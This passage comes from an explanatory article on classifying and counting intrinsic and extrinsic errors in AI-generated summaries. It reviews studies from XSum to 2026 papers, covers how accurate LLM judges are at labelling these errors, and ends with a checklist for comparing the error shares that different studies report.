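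Larger models have the same weakness. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of their five error types a faulty dialogue summary contained, it named at least one correct type in 76.3% of cases but gave exactly the right set in only 9.8%. Exact matching is demanding because one extra type makes the whole answer wrong. The researchers had also converted the human labels from another set of error types to their own five, so some apparent mistakes may be conversion errors.

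Ramnath and colleagues provide the most useful figures for newer judges, although both models in the table below have since had successors. They asked about one error class at a time, and four of their classes roughly match the intrinsic and extrinsic types:

| Error class | Closest type | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong linking (joins the wrong items from the dialogue) | Intrinsic | 68.8% | 54.1% |
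| Changed meaning | Intrinsic by contradiction | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Extrinsic conversation (something nobody said) | Extrinsic | 62.8% | 64.7% |
| Extrinsic context (an outside explanation) | Extrinsic | 72.9% | 73.2% |

These are balanced accuracies for whole summaries. Both judges did best on outside explanations and were close to chance on changed meaning, a class that includes exaggeration and misread idioms. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the judges accepted changes in meaning that the annotators, following a fairly strict standard, marked as errors. The researchers did not check whether the judges' stated reasons were sound, so some correct verdicts may rest on the wrong passage.

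Two studies outside summarisation found a similar gap. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) told models that a chatbot's answer contained a hallucination and asked whether it conflicted with the user's request, the earlier conversation or the facts. The best model scored 69.9% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and most of the others scored between 40% and 60%. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which examined AI agents doing industrial tasks, a judge found 92.2% of the hallucinations that people had marked. But the judge and the people disagreed about the type or location of 32 of these shared finds, nearly a quarter of the total of about 141 that the published rates imply.

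None of these studies tests a judge on the two-way choice between intrinsic and extrinsic errors in ordinary summaries. That choice should be easier than picking one of seven classes, but evaluators who want to rely on a judge for it will have to test it on hand-labelled examples first.

### Why the subtypes need a search and a date

A checker that reads only the source and the summary can label both "1931" and "1950" as additions, but it has no evidence of which is right. It can also detect that "Deputy Mayor Ana Ruiz" contradicts the article, but not that the title was correct until January.

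A language model used as a judge can draw on its stored knowledge, but it then has the same trouble with obscure facts and former titles as Cao and colleagues' classifier. If it shares training data with the summariser, it may also make the same mistakes.

The checker therefore needs a search tool, and it needs the reference date as part of its instructions, because a search without a date tends to return today's office-holder even when the article is from 2015. A reasonable automatic procedure follows the same order as the manual one:

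1. Have a model split the summary into short claims, decide whether the source entails, contradicts or is neutral towards each claim, and quote the sentence it relied on.
2. For every claim that is not entailed, have it identify the wrong or added words. An ordinary text search then shows whether they occur in the source, which gives the label by origin apart from paraphrases.
3. Send the unsupported claims to a model with a search tool, together with the reference date and the five possible results from the manual check.
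4. Have people check a random sample of the results, including claims that the model passed as faithful.

The studies above tested only parts of this procedure, so the sample in the last step has to be large enough to estimate each label's error rate separately. Rare labels such as "outdated" will need a larger share of the sample than their frequency suggests.

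## Reading the counts of intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Researchers usually report labelled errors as either a rate or a share. The extrinsic rate, for example, is the percentage of summaries that contain an extrinsic error, and the extrinsic share is the percentage of all errors that are extrinsic. A model's extrinsic rate can fall while its extrinsic share rises, so readers need to know which figure a paper reports.

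### The XSum experiment

The usual baseline is the study by Maynez and colleagues. They drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, one by the journalist and one by each of four systems. The systems were PTGEN, which can copy words straight from the article; TCONVS2S, which takes account of the article's topics; and two Transformers, TRANS2S and BERTS2S, of which only BERTS2S was pre-trained. Three annotators checked each of the 2,500 summaries. A summary counted as having an extrinsic error only if there was at least one word that all three labelled extrinsic, and the same rule applied to intrinsic errors.

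| Written by | Intrinsic error | Extrinsic error | Either | Extrinsic share of all marked spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 69% |
| TCONVS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 75% |
| TRANS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 73% |
| BERTS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 74% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | 87% |

The shares in the last column come from the published totals of every span that any annotator marked. The rates for the two types add up to more than the "either" column because at least 8% to 11% of summaries, depending on the system, contained both types. Requiring the annotators to agree unanimously lowers all the rates, and it probably lowers the intrinsic rates more, since the annotators seem to have agreed less often on intrinsic errors.

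PTGEN had the lowest extrinsic rate of the five systems and the highest intrinsic rate. Maynez and colleagues suggest that copying supplies words from the article but doesn't help a model connect them correctly. This is plausible, but the systems' intrinsic rates differ little relative to sampling error. With 500 summaries per system, a rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and only the journalists' intrinsic rate is clearly different from the others.

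Whether PTGEN or BERTS2S made more extrinsic errors also depends on whether we count summaries, spans or words. PTGEN had slightly fewer summaries with extrinsic errors and fewer extrinsic spans (1,424 against 1,520). But its spans were longer, so it had more extrinsic words, about 12,100 against 9,300. These word totals are estimates, calculated by multiplying the number of extrinsic spans by the average length of all spans, intrinsic and extrinsic.

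A second analysis in the same study shows roughly how the counts would change if intrinsic errors were defined as contradictions. The researchers ran a natural language inference model on the summaries. Of the system summaries that it did not class as entailment, it classed 53% to 65% as neutral and the rest as contradictions. If the neutral summaries are counted as extrinsic errors, extrinsic errors are a smaller majority than the 69% to 75% of spans in the table. But the model was trained on pairs of sentences, and it classed a fifth of the journalists' sentences as contradictions, which is hard to believe.

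### How the training summaries teach a model to add facts

The journalists had the highest extrinsic rate in the table and by far the lowest intrinsic rate. Because the systems learned from sentences like the journalists' and had no higher extrinsic rates, imitation could account for all of the systems' extrinsic errors. The systems' intrinsic errors were more than twice as common as the journalists', so imitation could account for less than half of them.

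Suppose the Norvale article is in the training data and the journalist's sentence reads "A library that has served Norvale since 1931 is to close". Training raises the probability that the model writes "1931" given the article. Because the article doesn't contain the year, the model can only learn something looser than copying, perhaps that stories about library closures begin with a founding year. Unlike the journalist, who knew the date, the model then has to guess a plausible year when it summarises a story about another library. The same habit can therefore produce mostly true additions in the training summaries and mostly false ones in the output.

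Goyal and Durrett tested this explanation by changing the training. They used an error detector to find unsupported words in XSum's reference summaries, then trained a summariser using a method that accounted for them. It made fewer factual errors than one trained the ordinary way. This is better evidence than the rates alone because they changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

### Later studies of news summaries

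Goyal and Durrett also labelled 100 summaries that BART generated for XSum articles and found that 60% of the errors were extrinsic. They attribute most of the intrinsic errors to BART combining information from distant parts of an article.

Their results for CNN/DailyMail were very different. Only 14% of the summaries they drew on contained errors, and most of these errors were intrinsic. Typically a model had shortened a sentence too far or run two together. One summary said that two boys from Delaware were "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The reference summaries in this dataset are more reliable, which fits the idea that models learn from XSum to add information. The ten models that produced these summaries were older than BART, though, so the dataset isn't the only difference.

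Tang and colleagues combined several sets of annotations and found that about 70% of errors on XSum and about half on CNN/DailyMail were extrinsic. The CNN/DailyMail share is probably too high, because they counted all of FRANK's wrong-entity errors as extrinsic.

They also compared three generations of models: those from before the Transformer, early Transformers, and a group including BART and PEGASUS. The extrinsic share of errors fell slightly on CNN/DailyMail and stayed at 70% on XSum. But on XSum, Maynez and colleagues' annotators labelled the two older generations, while two other teams labelled the newest, and those two teams' labels gave different mixtures of errors for BART. The models could therefore have changed even though the measured share stayed the same.

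### Bills and medical texts

In the study by Ramprasad and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 made more extrinsic errors on news than on bills or medical articles. In the two specialised domains, the experts mostly found misreadings of the source. News summaries also had the most errors overall, with an average of 0.44 faulty sentences per summary, compared with 0.38 for bills and 0.16 for medical articles. With 100 summaries in each domain, this comes to about 44, 38 and 16 faulty sentences. Reclassifying one sentence in the medical sample would therefore change the percentage of each error type by about six points, and the two doctors seldom flagged the same sentences.

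Ramprasad and colleagues suggest that the models had seen more news in training and so had more stored knowledge to add. In the first of two tests of this, they gave each model only an article's title and asked for an overview of the topic. They measured how much of the real article the overview reproduced using ROUGE-L recall. This score takes the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the article. Scores were higher for news articles.

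The score is a weak test of exposure because it favours short articles, and the news articles had about a third as many sentences as the others. A 300-word overview can match at most half of a 600-word news story but only 15% of a 2,000-word bill, however much the model knows about either. A headline may also reveal more of its story than a title reveals of its bill.

For the second test, the researchers searched C4, a collection of web pages used to train the original T5 models, for key terms from each title. The news searches returned more pages. But the researchers chose the terms by hand and counted only pages that contained every term, so the number of hits depends partly on how many terms they chose and how specialised those terms were. C4 is also only a stand-in for GPT-3.5's training data.

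Neither test compares individual articles. Both show that news scores higher on exposure and has more extrinsic errors, but with only three domains, any other feature that sets news apart could explain the errors equally well. One such feature is source length, since a long bill gives a model more to misread. Another is that XSum articles lack their opening sentence, which often contains names and places that belong in a summary. The models also copied most from the medical articles, which the researchers say may explain the low error rate there.

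They present the exposure explanation as a hypothesis that needs further work. A better test would stay within one domain and compare articles of similar length about famous and obscure subjects. If exposure is the cause, summaries of the articles about famous subjects should contain more additions.

Other medical studies suggest that the type of document matters as much as the field. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* examined summaries of calls about heart attack patients, in which the hallucinations were often inferences. One patient had cirrhosis and an altered mental state, and the summary included a brain disorder that liver disease can cause. Nobody on the call had mentioned the disorder, so the diagnosis is extrinsic under either definition. Other inaccuracies were uncommon, although several summaries reported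 a drug as given when the doctor had said only that it was ready or under consideration.

The errors in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* look more like misreadings. The models summarised reports of operations to remove blood clots from the brain. Naming the wrong side of the body accounted for 45% of the hallucinations, and naming the wrong reopened vessel for another 31%. These reports use many similar labels for vessel segments (M1, A1, P2), which are easy to mix up. Whether an error counts as intrinsic or extrinsic can still depend on the definition, because one model named an artery that did not appear in the report's findings.

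### The 95% figure for book summaries

*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest extrinsic share, at 95% of faithfulness errors. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read whole novels and wrote summaries in answer to questions about them. The researchers concluded that models have a "fundamental tendency" to generate plausible but unfounded content.

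The figure depends heavily on how the errors were labelled. The researchers cut the novels, which averaged about 101,000 tokens, into excerpts of about 4,000 tokens and based every question on one excerpt. The summariser read the whole book, but GPT-4o, which did the labelling, compared the summary with only that excerpt, on average one twenty-fifth of the book. The researchers instructed it to choose "out-of-article error" for anything it could not find in the text or reasonably infer from it, and they counted this class as extrinsic.

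Suppose a question concerns a chapter in which a detective visits a bar. The summary mentions that the detective's partner is recovering from a gunshot wound. This statement is faithful to the novel, in which the partner was shot six chapters earlier, but GPT-4o would label it an extrinsic error because the excerpt doesn't mention the wound.

The study's other results are consistent with this problem. For questions about themes, 46% of the sentences that matched none of the excerpt's key facts passed as faithful, compared with 58% of all sentences. For questions about plot, the figures were 27% and 55%. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that models hallucinate more when they stray from the key facts, but the same gap would also appear if many of those sentences described other chapters.

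Questions about themes may also raise the extrinsic count, because they encourage interpretation. The evaluators' instructions put unsupported opinions in the out-of-article class, so a debatable remark about a character's motives would count as extrinsic. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), which uses the same four error types, also includes "subjective opinions, or biases" in that class.

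In the study's defence, experts judged that 98% of the questions could be answered from the excerpt, so many of the summary sentences were probably about the excerpt. GPT-4o also matched the experts' judgements of whether a sentence was faithful with an accuracy of 91.6%, but the experts did not check its choice of error type. The true extrinsic share is probably lower than 95%, but finding out how much lower would require checking the flagged sentences against the whole books.

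By contrast, *HALoGEN* found that only 17% of errors were extrinsic. People labelled the errors and discarded any case where it was unclear whether the source supported the statement. This may have removed more extrinsic errors than intrinsic, because a direct contradiction is usually easier to recognise. The extrinsic share also varied by model. In a separate sample of 50 errors by the small model OLMo 7B, it was 46%.

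### Counts from 2026

Counts of intrinsic and extrinsic errors lag behind model releases. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* tested fairly recent models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models) but did not sort their errors into intrinsic and extrinsic. It does show how much true information from outside the source can affect a comparison. It scored summaries first against the source alone and then against the source and the web together, on a scale where 1 means full support.

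One of their five datasets, SciNews, pairs research papers with summaries for the general public. The human summaries scored 0.689 when checked against the papers alone, while those from the five models scored between 0.724 and 0.752. When web evidence also counted, the human summaries scored higher than the models' summaries, as they did on the other four datasets under both checks. The researchers attribute the reversal to people adding background on purpose, while models more often invent what they add. The reversal supports the claim about people, but the claim about models would need a count of true and false additions, which the researchers do not provide.

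*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* found a similar pattern in cancer research. An automatic check put the hallucination rate at 40.6% for plain-language summaries written by human experts and 9.6% for scientific summaries written by a model. The researchers suspect that the experts added explanations for lay readers. But the two sets of summaries came from different datasets and were written for different readers, so the rates aren't a fair comparison of people and models.

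Hospitals that count error types may use categories other than intrinsic and extrinsic. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations at a Japanese hospital: 12 "contextual" errors, six fabrications and one error about a cause. The fabrications look extrinsic, which would make the extrinsic share 32%, but a contextual error might be of either type. The severity ratings are more useful, because they show that five of the six fabrications were major errors, compared with five of the 12 contextual errors.

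### When the share rises and the number falls

A rising extrinsic share does not mean that a model is adding more. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, counted the faulty sentences in GPT-4's summaries of 50 news articles in English and 50 in a task that required Chinese summaries of English articles. Their totals and percentages imply these numbers:

| GPT-4's summaries | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Total | Extrinsic share |
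|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Chinese | 6 | 10 | 16 | 38% |
| In English | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

The English summaries have a higher extrinsic share but fewer extrinsic errors, because the number of intrinsic errors is lower by an even larger proportion. The counts are so small that the difference may be due to chance, but the same effect can occur with larger counts. If a new model makes far fewer intrinsic errors and slightly fewer extrinsic errors than the old one, its extrinsic share will be higher. Someone who sees only the share might conclude that the new model makes more extrinsic errors.

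Averages can also mislead. Pu and colleagues report that 62% of the errors in human-written summaries were extrinsic, but this figure is an average over five tasks in which a task with 13 errors counts as much as one with 62. If all 151 errors count equally, the share is about 71%. For GPT-4, the share is about 40% by either method.

### A checklist for comparing two studies

The published shares vary so much that a reader could find support for almost any view of how models go wrong:

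| Study | Errors counted | Labelled by | Extrinsic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HALoGEN* | Unsupported statements by the more capable models | People | 17% |
| Pu and colleagues | Faulty sentences by GPT-4 in five tasks | People | 40% |
| Tang and colleagues | Errors in CNN/DailyMail summaries | People, in several teams | About 50% |
| Goyal and Durrett | Errors in BART's XSum summaries | People | 60% |
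| Tang and colleagues | Errors in XSum summaries | People, in several teams | About 70% |
| Deng and colleagues | Faulty sentences in summaries of novels | GPT-4o | 95% |

A reader should check seven things before comparing two studies' counts of intrinsic or extrinsic errors. The most serious difference is in the definition, because the studies may then be counting different errors under the same name.

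1. Definition. Read the definition itself and not just the citation. Lee and colleagues, for example, count reasoning errors as intrinsic, while Agnimo and colleagues use "intrinsic" for anything that the supplied text doesn't support.
2. Unit. Find out whether the figure refers to summaries, sentences, spans or words, and whether it is a rate or a share. Where possible, work out the number of errors of each type per 100 summaries for both studies.
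3. True additions. Check whether the researchers counted them as errors, left them out or gave them a separate label. Look at the prompt too. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, the SciNews prompt invited models to explain technical terms, while the prompts for the other four datasets forbade outside information.
4. Reference date. This matters only if the studies report how many additions were true, outdated or false. Two teams that label the same old articles five years apart may disagree about every job title.
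5. Source length. Check that the sources are of similar length and that the annotator or judge read all of the source. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, raters scored human summaries of SciNews papers as more faithful than the models' by 0.26 points out of 5 for the shortest third of papers and 0.57 for the longest.
6. Case selection. Only a random sample shows how common each type is. The builders of *LongNovel* deliberately balanced its eight error types, so its mixture reflects their design and not how models behave.
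7. Labeller. If software assigned the labels, look for its accuracy on each type separately. Judges like those that Ramnath and colleagues tested, which notice outside explanations more reliably than changed meanings, will tend to overstate the extrinsic share.
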